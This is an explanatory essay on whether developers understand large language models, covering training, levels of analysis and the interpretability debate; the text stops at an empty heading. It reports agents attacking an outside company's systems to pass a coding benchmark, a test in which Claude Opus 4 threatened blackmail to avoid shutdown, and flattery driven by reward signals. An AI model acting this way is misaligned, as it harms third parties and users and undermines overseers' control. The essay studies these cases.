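# Whether anyone understands large language models: users, developers and explainers

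## How a chatbot is built, and what explaining it could mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are products that let people use such a model through a chat window. The engineers who make these models write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the program's output resembles good text. Those numbers then determine the model's answers, rather than instructions the engineers wrote for answering questions. Researchers disagree about whether people who make a model this way understand it, and they often mean different things by "understand".

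### From text to weights

Before a model can process text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness" and passes on as the identification numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The cuts are based on how often strings of letters occur together, without regard to grammar, so "appiness" can be a unit.

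The model is a network of many layers of simple arithmetic. Each token enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these lists by stored numbers, the weights, and adds up the results. Some layers also mix information between tokens. For example, the list for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The network's final output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The product picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next. Because of the draw, the same question can get different answers. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that the rule for picking is a product setting, separate from what the model has learned.

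The small research model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) has 16 layers, a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens and 1.48 billion weights. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop models, covers two larger models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

A new network starts with random weights, and its output is gibberish. Pretraining changes that by making the network predict the next token, over and over, in a huge body of text. Take a text that contains "The capital of Peru is Lima", and treat "Lima" as one token. The network receives everything up to "is" and returns its probabilities. Suppose "Lima" gets 0.2. The training program turns this into a score called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the right token received:

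loss = −ln(0.2) = 1.61

A probability of 1 would have given a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.01 a loss of 4.61. Next, for each weight, the program works out a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Then it moves every weight a short way against its slope:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a slope of 0.3 and a step size of 0.001, a weight goes down by 0.0003. One step hardly changes the probability of "Lima". After many steps, the network may give "Lima" a probability of 0.5, and the loss is then −ln(0.5) = 0.69. Training on the other sentences in the text adjusts the same weights, so no weight is reserved for the fact about Peru.

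Nobody types in that fact or chooses the 0.0003. Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers decide the type of network, the learning algorithm and the material the network learns from, but not normally the values of the weights. The computer finds those values by running the training procedure that developers write.

### From base model to chatbot

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer anyone. Given a question, it may well produce three more, as if continuing an exam paper. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI publishes openly, describes the later stages of training in order. Midtraining and an extension to long documents complete the base model. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning then turn it into an assistant.

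In supervised fine-tuning, the network trains on example requests, each followed by the kind of reply the developers want. The arithmetic is the same as in the Lima example. People or existing models write the replies, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about how the company updates ChatGPT.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own replies rather than by copying example replies. It produces several replies to a prompt, and the developers' software gives each one a score, called the reward signal. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI combines many signals, some of which count more than others. They cover whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. For mathematics, a program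 can check the result. The developers of Olmo 3 discarded prompts that the model already got right too often, because those provided little information. If every reply to a prompt earns the same score, training can't favour one over another.

The leading companies describe much the same sequence in less detail. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists public web pages, private datasets and text from other models as training data. In post-training, the company aims to align the model with the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and paid crowd workers help by choosing between answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of intermediate text before they reply.

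Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the same weights that pretraining produced, which hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin lists as a common misconception the idea that these later stages add a filter on top of an unchanged core. Products may also have filters, but those are separate software.

When training ends, the weights stop changing. A chatbot can seem to remember last week's conversation because the product stored some notes and added them to the text that the model receives. The company also adds a system prompt before the user's message, with standing instructions in plain language on matters such as tone or subjects to avoid. A system prompt can change every answer without changing the weights.

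### Five questions in one

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan and the chatbot praises it lavishly. Someone who asks how this happened could want any of the following explanations.

- What are the parts? An answer lists the layers, the weights, the multiplications and the chips that carry them out.
- What did the developers train the system to do? They trained it to predict the next token, and then to produce replies that earn high scores.
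- What procedure do the trained weights carry out? The network might compute some estimate of the plan's quality, which later layers override. Or it might compute nothing of the kind, and the praise might depend only on the hopeful tone of the message. The reply would read the same.
- Why did it give this answer, to this user, on this occasion? The wording of the request, the system prompt, earlier messages and the random draw can all play a part.
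- Which part of training caused the habit? Perhaps the example answers were full of compliments, or one of the reward signals favoured them.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Zednik retells a well-known story, which he thinks is probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather. Its makers knew what they had trained it to do but were wrong about the procedure it used.

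Zednik takes a real example from Hupkes and colleagues (2018), who studied small networks that evaluate nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One method is to finish the inner brackets first: 2 − 3 gives −1, adding 7 gives 6, and 5 − 6 gives −1. Another is to keep a running total from left to right, flipping signs along the way: 5 − 2 gives 3, adding 3 gives 6, and 6 − 7 gives −1. Both give −1, so the final answer doesn't show which method a network uses, but their intermediate values differ. Just after the 3, the bracket method should hold −1 and the running total should be 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read such values out of the first one's internal activity, and the results fitted the running total better. Zednik notes, however, that reading out a value like this does not give anyone a way to change what the network does.

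An internal explanation identifies the processes inside the trained model that produced a behaviour. It can describe the procedure in general or how it ran on one occasion. A training explanation identifies the data or reward signals that gave the model a behaviour. The two differ as an account of how a muscle contracts differs from an account of the exercise that strengthened it. Zednik similarly warns that the program a trained network executes is not the learning algorithm that produced it.

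OpenAI has published a training explanation for a habit much like the one in the business-plan example. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT's model noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes "may have played a part" in combination, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable replies. This explanation is plausible, but withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once, so it could not show which of them mattered. OpenAI was explaining the training, so it did not describe what happens inside the network when the model produces a compliment.

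### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists have had a similar problem for much longer, because they did not build the brain either. Many of them use a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding an information-processing machine requires understanding it at three levels. An old-style chess program, which a programmer wrote line by line, illustrates these levels.

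The computational level, despite its name, concerns what the machine does and why that is the right thing to do. The chess program receives a position and must return a move that helps to win. The algorithmic level concerns how the program does this. One program might store the board as 64 numbers, try every sequence of four moves, count the pieces left at the end and choose the best line. Another might look the position up in a table of old games. The implementation level concerns the physical machine that runs the program. Marr stressed that these levels constrain one another only loosely. Two inventors had once built a noughts-and-crosses machine out of a wooden construction toy, and it followed the same unbeatable procedure as ordinary computer programs.

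Someone who knows that a chess program looks only four moves ahead can set a trap that closes on the sixth. Knowing that the program plays chess is not enough to work out this limit, and finding it from a wiring diagram would take a great deal of further work. In the old kind of program, the programmer chose the limit and can look it up. When developers instead train a network on a million games, they choose the task and the arithmetic, but they do not specify whether the network should search ahead or memorise.

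Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to chatbots. They regard the training objective as well understood, because people wrote it, and they show that investigators can learn a surprising amount from it. A model trained to predict text ought to do better when the correct answer is a common string than when it is a rare one, even where that should make no difference. Some of the same researchers had tested this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by asking it to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. Knowing the training task therefore allowed researchers to predict a strange failure. It did not show them what the network was doing instead of counting, and Ku and colleagues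 note that developers do not define the algorithms of such models beforehand.

Writers disagree about where the lower boundary of the algorithmic level lies. Keller and Eisenmann treat the computer hardware as the physical level, which they call well understood, and describe the matrix multiplications as a well-defined algorithm. Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons and the circuits they form at the implementation level. The multiplications are better counted among the parts than as the algorithm, because a network with random weights performs the same multiplications as a finished chatbot but produces nonsense. The multiplications alone therefore don't make a procedure for answering questions. The algorithmic level is what a particular set of weights makes them accomplish.

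How much anyone needs to know at each level is less clear. Marr's collaborator Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, held that a complete explanation must cover all three levels. Marr thought the task mattered most and compared studying neurons alone to trying to understand bird flight "by studying only feathers". But he also allowed that some phenomena need explaining at only one or two levels. People still disagree about whether knowing the parts and the task is enough to understand a language model.

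### Who is asking, and who is explaining

The same model can be clear to one person and obscure to another. Zednik builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Which elements matter depends on the person's job. In a bank that uses a program to rate loan applications, a clerk needs to know the format for the date of birth, while an engineer correcting a bias in the ratings needs to know what happens between input and output. The engineer can usually read every weight in the system but may still not know this.

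Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles around a machine-learning system, from creating it to auditing it. One person can hold several. For example, someone who follows a route-planning app operates the system, makes the decision and lives with the result. A coarser division is enough for chatbots. A user is someone who uses a chatbot without having built it. A developer trains or maintains the model itself, so an engineer at Anthropic is a developer of Claude and an ordinary user of ChatGPT. Firms that build a product on a finished model, such as a booking assistant or a tutoring service, are application developers. They write system prompts and connect the model to other software, but they did not train it, and their position is in some ways closer to the user's than to the model developer's.

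An explainer is anyone or anything that tells others how a model works, such as a researcher, a journalist, a teacher or the model itself. Users can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, and it will produce a fluent explanation. The network generates this explanation the same way it generates all its other text, token by token from the same weights. Nothing in the process described so far guarantees that the explanation matches the computation that produced the answer.

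## The view that not even the makers understand these systems

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the best-known statement of this view in April 2025, in an essay called *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be. When a model summarises a financial document, he said, its makers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it picks one word over another, or why it makes a mistake after getting nearly everything else right.

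The words "specific or precise" limit Amodei's claim. He does not deny that developers know the arithmetic, the training objective and the broad type of data. On this view, they don't know the algorithmic level, meaning the procedure that the trained weights carry out, so they can't give an internal explanation of a particular answer.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said something similar in Geneva in May 2024. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, asked whether OpenAI could yet reach inside a model and let it teach chemistry but not how to make a chemical weapon. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman replied, according to dig.watch's transcript, *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). The headline of Inquirer's report, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works*, was stronger than his statement.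 In the same interview he called the behaviour of these systems "extremely well characterized".

The view was already common in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. That year Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, wrote in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that experts could not yet interpret the inner workings of these models. Bowman also wrote that a company that pays to train a larger model is buying a "mystery box".

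Researchers at the companies were still saying such things in 2026, about far more capable models. In September Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose team stress-tests the company's methods for keeping models to their intended goals, wrote that checking models was becoming really hard and that researchers would need new techniques to keep up. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted this beside Altman's remark that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", which concerns AI's effects on the world rather than how the models work. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who has studied the insides of neural networks for longer than almost anyone, told an audience at the Vatican that researchers still do not fully understand what happens inside the models. Madhyamam reported the speech in *AI's inner workings remain mysterious and unsettling, says Anthropic co-founder*.

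These statements rest on four claims: nobody wrote the weights, the models developed abilities nobody specified, the network's units don't have clear single functions, and changes to training have effects developers don't foresee.

### Nobody wrote the weights

Amodei points out that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. A developer can find the code that calculates the tip, and perhaps the colleague who wrote it. Nobody wrote such code for a language model's knowledge that Lima is the capital of Peru, which depends on weights that the training program found. Developers leave the search to a program because, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, no researcher knows how to pick good values beforehand.

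People who hold this view like to compare training with gardening. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told Quanta that anyone can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" Amodei repeats Olah's saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". He explains in a footnote that a gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, and a developer chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but neither chooses the exact structure that results.

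Developers have no blueprint for these systems, and people cannot read the finished weights as one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares someone who studies a network to a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly and can move atoms at will. The physicist would still have to work out why storms form. Developers can look up any weight and record what every part of the network does with a given prompt, but according to Quanta, the numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

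Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, has mixed feelings about the gardening comparison. It quickly shows how people can create something without fully understanding it, but it doesn't explain what they fail to understand, or why. It can also exaggerate how hard the systems are to understand, since botanists know a good deal about how tomato plants work without having built them. Nobody wrote the weights, so nobody has a plan of the finished network to consult, but researchers might still work one out.

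### Abilities that nobody specified

Developers choose how to score a network's predictions but do not specify how it should make them. A network that must predict the next word in many kinds of documents will do better if it can follow a game, keep track of which character in a story has the key, or add numbers. Training may therefore produce any of these skills, although no developer asked for them.

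Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* describes a demonstration from March 2023. The philosopher Raphaël Millière gave GPT a program to compute the 83rd number in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The model had no tool for running code, yet it returned the correct 17-digit number. It got the number wrong when Millière asked for it without supplying the program, so it had probably not memorised the answer. Other researchers confirmed that models could carry out programs in this way, though the models failed when the calculations became too complex.

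The same article describes a more controlled case from Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard and elsewhere. They trained a small network on the written moves of millions of games of Othello, without showing it the board or telling it that there was one. Using a second network, much like the one Hupkes and colleagues used for nested sums, they could read the positions of the pieces from the first network's internal activity. When they altered that activity so that it represented a black piece as white, the first network's next moves changed to suit the altered board. The network was therefore using its representation of the board, which was not just a coincidental pattern.

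Trott offers the analogy of a machine of cogs and levers that engineers train to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes, and that turns out to have learned to drive. The engineers know what they trained it to do, but they have some guesses about why driving helped and only a partial idea of which cogs steer.

Some of these surprises are now out of date. Developers now train models for mathematics and programming on purpose, so skill with code is no longer unplanned. Unwanted behaviour is a better current example. Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) attacked an outside company's systems as a means of solving a coding benchmark. OpenAI had specified the task, but no one had specified the attack. One agent described the attack in its intermediate text as "outside intended scope" and then recommended continuing.

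### Units that respond to many things

A network contains small units that researchers call neurons. Each neuron combines its weighted inputs into a single number and passes it on. A neuron is active when that number is far from zero. If every neuron were active for just one thing, such as dogs or the past tense, researchers could label them all and begin to interpret the network. Early work on image networks was encouraging. Amodei recalls a neuron for cars that drew on neurons for wheels.

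Other neurons made no apparent sense. In Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to Amodei, when Anthropic's founders began to study language models in 2021, the vast majority of neurons were "an incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts.

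The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, and has to represent three subjects. Wolves activate only A, leases activate only B, and violins activate both. A later layer can still tell the three apart, but A is now active for two unrelated subjects, wolves and violins. A text about a wolf that signs a lease would activate both neurons and look like a text about violins, but the arrangement works because such texts are rare.

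If networks do this on a large scale, a label on a single neuron is of little use. Researchers have to find the combinations, which they call features. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher who had helped to establish this picture, said that it was mostly wrong. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the classic examples were misreadings. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Cammarata also reports early results for Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate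 "poles". About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Jobs that look unrelated often grew out of a single one. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some independent support. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both (the program is called John the Ripper), which explains a pairing that would otherwise seem arbitrary. In the cases they sampled, a neuron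 added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

Other specialists are less impressed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). *Media Monitor* reported that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internals. There is no agreed way to measure this, so Hilton's figure is best read as an emphatic "very little". It is also compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, because someone could label nearly every part of a machine and still be unable to say how the parts together produced a particular result.

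The number of parts involved therefore matters a lot. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, meaning only a few matter for any one token. In the model they tested, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of the network chosen for each token raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models of different sizes, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. All of these models are open, and as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*,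 outsiders cannot tell whether the findings carry over to the leading companies' private models.

Amodei's description of neurons as hopelessly mixed up looks much weaker than it did in 2025, but a more modest version of the point he drew from it holds. Researchers can't simply read what a neuron does off the weights, so they find out by watching it and running experiments.

### Changes with unforeseen effects

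A programmer who changes one line of ordinary software can usually trace which other parts depend on it, but a change in a language model's training data or reward signals can move any of its weights, and all of its skills depend on the same weights. Many different sets of weights can also earn a high score in training, and the developers' instructions don't determine which set training produces. For example, both better advice and flattery could win users' approval when OpenAI made its April 2025 update, and the updated model flattered users.

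OpenAI has also said that "more research is needed" to understand why some versions of its models invented facts more often than earlier ones, according to the June 2025 edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Axios took the quotation from a ChatGPT answer that a person at OpenAI confirmed was accurate. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* describes ordinary training in similar terms. Developers feed a model carefully chosen data, "crossing our fingers", and if the result is bad they train it again on different data.

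A design change can have benefits that its makers did not intend. Engineers changed the design of image networks to help the deeper layers learn, and years later Cammarata found that the same changes had made those layers easier to interpret. Researchers had been able to interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of Inception v1. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with the newer design, they could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent.

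Bowman's 2023 list began with the observation that models improve predictably as companies spend more on them. Developers could predict the loss, which falls along a smooth curve, but not which abilities would appear at which point on the curve.

Amodei's main worry is safety. If developers can't predict harmful behaviour from a model's insides, they can't rule it out. They discover ways of tricking a model into giving dangerous help only by trying them, and they have no way to detect a deceptive model's planning while it is happening. Nanda argues more simply, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, that people are probably safer if they understand a potentially dangerous thing.

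Amodei still thinks the models can be understood. Most of the essay is about progress, and he bets strongly that within five to ten years researchers will have a reliable way to diagnose problems inside even very advanced models, something like a medical scan. Anthropic aims to detect most problems this way by 2027. Amodei fears that the models will become too powerful before such a method exists.

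### Aspirin, steam engines and tomatoes

Doctors have long used some drugs without knowing how they work, which counts against Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". When Bayer began to sell aspirin in 1899, chemists knew the structure of the molecule and doctors knew that it relieved pain and fever, but nobody knew how. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. Trott mentions anaesthesia, which surgeons have used since the 1840s and which scientists still can't fully explain. Drug companies also employ many people to find out how their own products work. This is evidence against a related claim Axios made in September 2026, that leading companies had never before created whole divisions to understand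 their own inventions.

Steam engines are a weaker precedent. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented his improvement in 1769. Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics followed around 1850. For more than a century, engineers built engines without the theory that explains their limits. But Newcomen knew what every valve was for, and he knew that the steam condensed and the pressure of the air then pushed the piston down. The developers of language models lack a full theory of why their method works so well, and they also don't know what most of the parts do.

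Aspirin is a closer comparison, because its makers knew exactly what it was made of but had no idea how it worked. However, the mechanism Bayer did not understand was in the human body, which it had not made, whereas the unknown mechanism of a chatbot is inside the product itself.

The gardening comparison is awkward for Amodei here. If a language model is like a tomato plant, this sort of ignorance is as old as farming, since farmers bred wheat and cattle for thousands of years before anyone had heard of genes. Amodei's own footnote lists other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain.

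Language models are in one way much easier to investigate than aspirin was, because a developer can read every number in a model, change one of them, run the same prompt again and compare the results. Vane could not experiment on patients with that kind of control. But aspirin stayed the same for those 72 years and did only a few things, so doctors in 1960 could draw on what had happened to patients in 1910. Companies replace their models every few months, and what people have learned about one may not be true of the next. If Cammarata is right, interpretability researchers themselves spent years applying a lesson from an old network to new ones.

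Amodei's claim is wrong if taken literally. A narrower version is more defensible: it is hard to think of another kind of product whose makers produced all of it, can inspect every part, and still don't know what most of the parts do. The neural networks that read handwritten cheques for banks in the 1990s also fit that description, but they are the same kind of technology.

### Makers who keep selling

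Anthropic and OpenAI sell systems that their leaders say they do not understand, and some critics regard the claim of mystery as marketing. Amodei's essay indirectly answers them by arguing that opacity loses customers. Businesses avoid using models in high-stakes finance and safety-critical work because nobody can put firm limits on the models' errors. Laws that require lenders to explain mortgage decisions can rule out unexplainable models altogether. But Amodei also writes that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries that will pay for explanations. He therefore has some interest in persuading buyers that opacity is a serious problem and that his company is solving it. Goodfire, which sells interpretability, has a similar interest.

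People who do not sell chatbots also hold this view. One is the physicist John Hopfield, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for early work on neural networks. Delgado (2026), in *John Hopfield, Premio Nobel de Física, sobre la IA*, quotes him as saying he is very nervous about something so powerful whose workings people do not understand.

In Geneva, Thompson asked Altman whether OpenAI's not understanding what is happening in its models was a reason to stop releasing more powerful ones. Altman answered that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, but people know that he can follow rules and can ask him to explain his thinking. He said there are other ways to understand a system, such as studying its behaviour. That is reasonable up to a point, but people have long experience of other people, and the attack of July 2026 took place after years of such study.

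Amodei can't give the same answer, because he considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. He carries on building them because he doesn't believe anyone can stop. He writes that AI's economic value makes the market too strong to resist, and that companies and governments can at most influence the direction of development and gain some time for interpretability to catch up.

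## The view that the makers do understand them

Some critics reject Amodei's premise. They say that developers do know how these systems work, and that claims to the contrary are a mistake or a sales pitch. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel make this case most forcefully in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a preprint from Radboud University Nijmegen. They consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend "mysterianism", the idea that people cannot understand the human mind, to a machine that people built.

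### A mechanism that people designed

Guest and colleagues list what experts know about artificial neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models. Experts know a network's structure, because they designed and built it, and they know what it is for. They also know the mathematical function they want it to approximate, which pairs each input with a target output. In the example of the capital of Peru, the input is the text up to "is" and the target is "Lima".

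The preprint also compares the network's units to logistic regression, according to Alon Zakai, a Google software engineer with a doctorate in neural computation, who published a reply in June 2026. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a teacher wants to know how likely a student is to pass an exam after x hours of study. The method fits two numbers to past results, a weight w and an offset b, and calculates

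probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(wx + b))

With w = 1 and b = −4, the formula gives a 0.88 probability of passing after six hours of study and 0.27 after three. Statisticians understand this formula thoroughly and can explain that a weight of 1 means each extra hour multiplies the odds of passing by e, or about 2.7.

An artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple function. Guest and colleagues argue that experts who understand one neuron already have a mechanistic understanding of hundreds or thousands of them.

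The teacher can interpret the weight because the input is the number of hours studied, but deep inside a network, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons. Its weights only show how strongly those outputs affect it, so someone who doesn't know what the other neurons respond to can't interpret the weights as the teacher can.

Their stronger point is that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", sometimes behave in ways that people cannot predict or control. A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another, has short equations, but a tiny change in its starting position soon produces a completely different swing. Physicists still say they understand it. The surprises described in the previous section therefore do not prove by themselves that developers lack understanding. A developer can also find out what a chatbot will say, by running a copy with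 the same random draws, without being able to explain why it says that.

Guest and colleagues do admit that people don't understand one thing, the data that the model stores in compressed form. They compare a library of paper documents with a digital version that people can search using a query language. The query language may be sophisticated, but the interesting thing to understand is what the documents contain. On this view, a network likewise only stores data about the world, and what puzzles people about the network is something they don't know about the world.

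Many experts say that they do not understand neural networks, but Guest and colleagues argue that "understanding" is not a technical term in these statements, and that people use it to sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious. The preprint fits a wider campaign that Guest describes on the web page *Critical AI*, which aims to teach people to tell hype from sound claims in computer science.

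Some scientists share at least the first half of this view. Trott submitted a manuscript on how language models use context to work out the meanings of words. One reviewer objected that further research on the mechanism was unnecessary because people already know, more or less, how these models work. The other reviewers liked the paper, and Trott doubts that the objection is widespread.

The complaint is also older than chatbots. In a 2016 workshop talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Tal Yarkoni used the word "mysterian" for researchers who said they understood little about what neural networks learn, whether in brains or in computers. Yarkoni found this surprising, because many of those researchers plainly understood an enormous amount, and troubling, because if they were right there was little reason to expect progress. Yarkoni advised researchers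 to largely set aside the question of what information a network contains and to study its architecture and algorithms. Guest and colleagues, by contrast, think only the contents are left to understand.

In 2023 the argument appeared in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. Matt Welsh wrote there that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work", and a critic replied by asking what it would mean to actually understand one.

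### What companies could tell but don't

In *The Black Box Myth*, the media artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) agrees with Amodei that nobody can yet trace or precisely edit the connections inside a large network. But Salvaggio objects that companies let this real gap hide other things they know perfectly well.

Salvaggio's list of those things includes the system prompt, the training data, the criteria for assessing that data, and any changes the product makes to a user's text before the model receives it or to the reply before the user sees it. People at the company made these decisions. Interpretability research cannot reveal them, but the company could publish them. Salvaggio calls such disclosure "transparency" and distinguishes it from interpretability.

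Elon Musk's chatbot Grok is an example. Musk had promised an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. According to Salvaggio, Grok turned out to be a standard language model that sounded different because of one English sentence in its system prompt, which called for "truthful and based insights" and for challenging mainstream narratives if necessary.

Disclosure would remedy only one of the two kinds of ignorance. If a court ordered a company to hand over a system prompt, the company could do so the same day. But it couldn't hand over the procedure by which the weights produce a compliment in response to a weak business plan, because it doesn't know that procedure. OpenAI keeps its weights secret, while those of Olmo 3 are public. When a company publishes its weights, outsiders get the same very long list of numbers that its developers have.

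Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, makes a similar distinction after seeing a lecture slide that called AI systems black boxes. People who only exchange text with a chatbot can't look inside it because they don't have access. People who have the weights can look, but they haven't finished making sense of what they see. Henry compares their position to that of biologists, who have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

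Salvaggio recalls that earlier campaigners used "black box" mainly to mean secrecy. They wanted to know what data and rules banks were using to automate loan decisions. Some of those questions still have recorded answers, which is easy to forget when company leaders talk about the mystery of neural networks.

Salvaggio goes too far, however, in explaining what the models do. In one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company and received emails implying that the engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It threatened blackmail in 84 per cent of its replies. Salvaggio says there is no hidden moral reasoning to explain, because the prompt left only two options, blackmail or accepting shutdown, and the model simply continued the text. The prompt explains why blackmail was an option, but not why the model threatened it in 84 per cent of replies rather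 than 10. Salvaggio argues more generally that whatever appears most often in the training data appears most often in the output. That is too simple for a chatbot, because reinforcement learning also changes what a model tends to write. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update could make its chatbot more flattering without any increase in flattery on the internet.

### The level in the middle

Zakai accepts nearly everything on the preprint's list. In Marr's terms, developers understand the task at the top and the arithmetic at the bottom, and Zakai agrees that this is a fundamental and important kind of understanding. Developers don't understand the algorithmic level in between.

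Zakai gives the example of a scene from an invented fantasy novel in which a soldier shouts at a large man called Crevyzik to run. Asked for a one-sentence summary, a model correctly wrote that a soldier was urging Crevyzik to flee. The name had surely never appeared in the training text. The network might sort words into parts of speech and treat any name as a variable, like x in algebra, or it might rely on looser statistical patterns in the surrounding words. Zakai thinks the first is more likely and cites some evidence that models track grammar, but the question is contested and nobody knows the details.

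Such details can have practical consequences. Zakai asks readers to imagine an app that counts carbohydrates for people with diabetes. Buyers who know what the app is for and what kind of phone it runs on would still want to know whether it looks foods up in a database compiled by experts and whether it allows for nutrients that interfere with one another.

Zakai answers the argument from single units with an example from physics. Physicists knew how individual particles move and collide before they understood how vast numbers of them behave together, and statistical mechanics, the theory that explained this, was a real advance. Networks are a more extreme case. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function as closely as desired, and that networks run repeatedly in a loop can in principle carry out any computation. A single unit can do neither.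 These proofs are about what some set of weights could do, and Zakai admits that nobody knows how much of that range training explores.

Some people answer that a model is "only" matrix multiplication or next-token prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this the "Re-description Fallacy" because it redescribes the system without identifying which causal mechanisms are at work. Gyges makes the point in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* with a comparison to rivers, since someone who knows that rivers are just water still knows almost nothing about any given river.

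### Either, but not both

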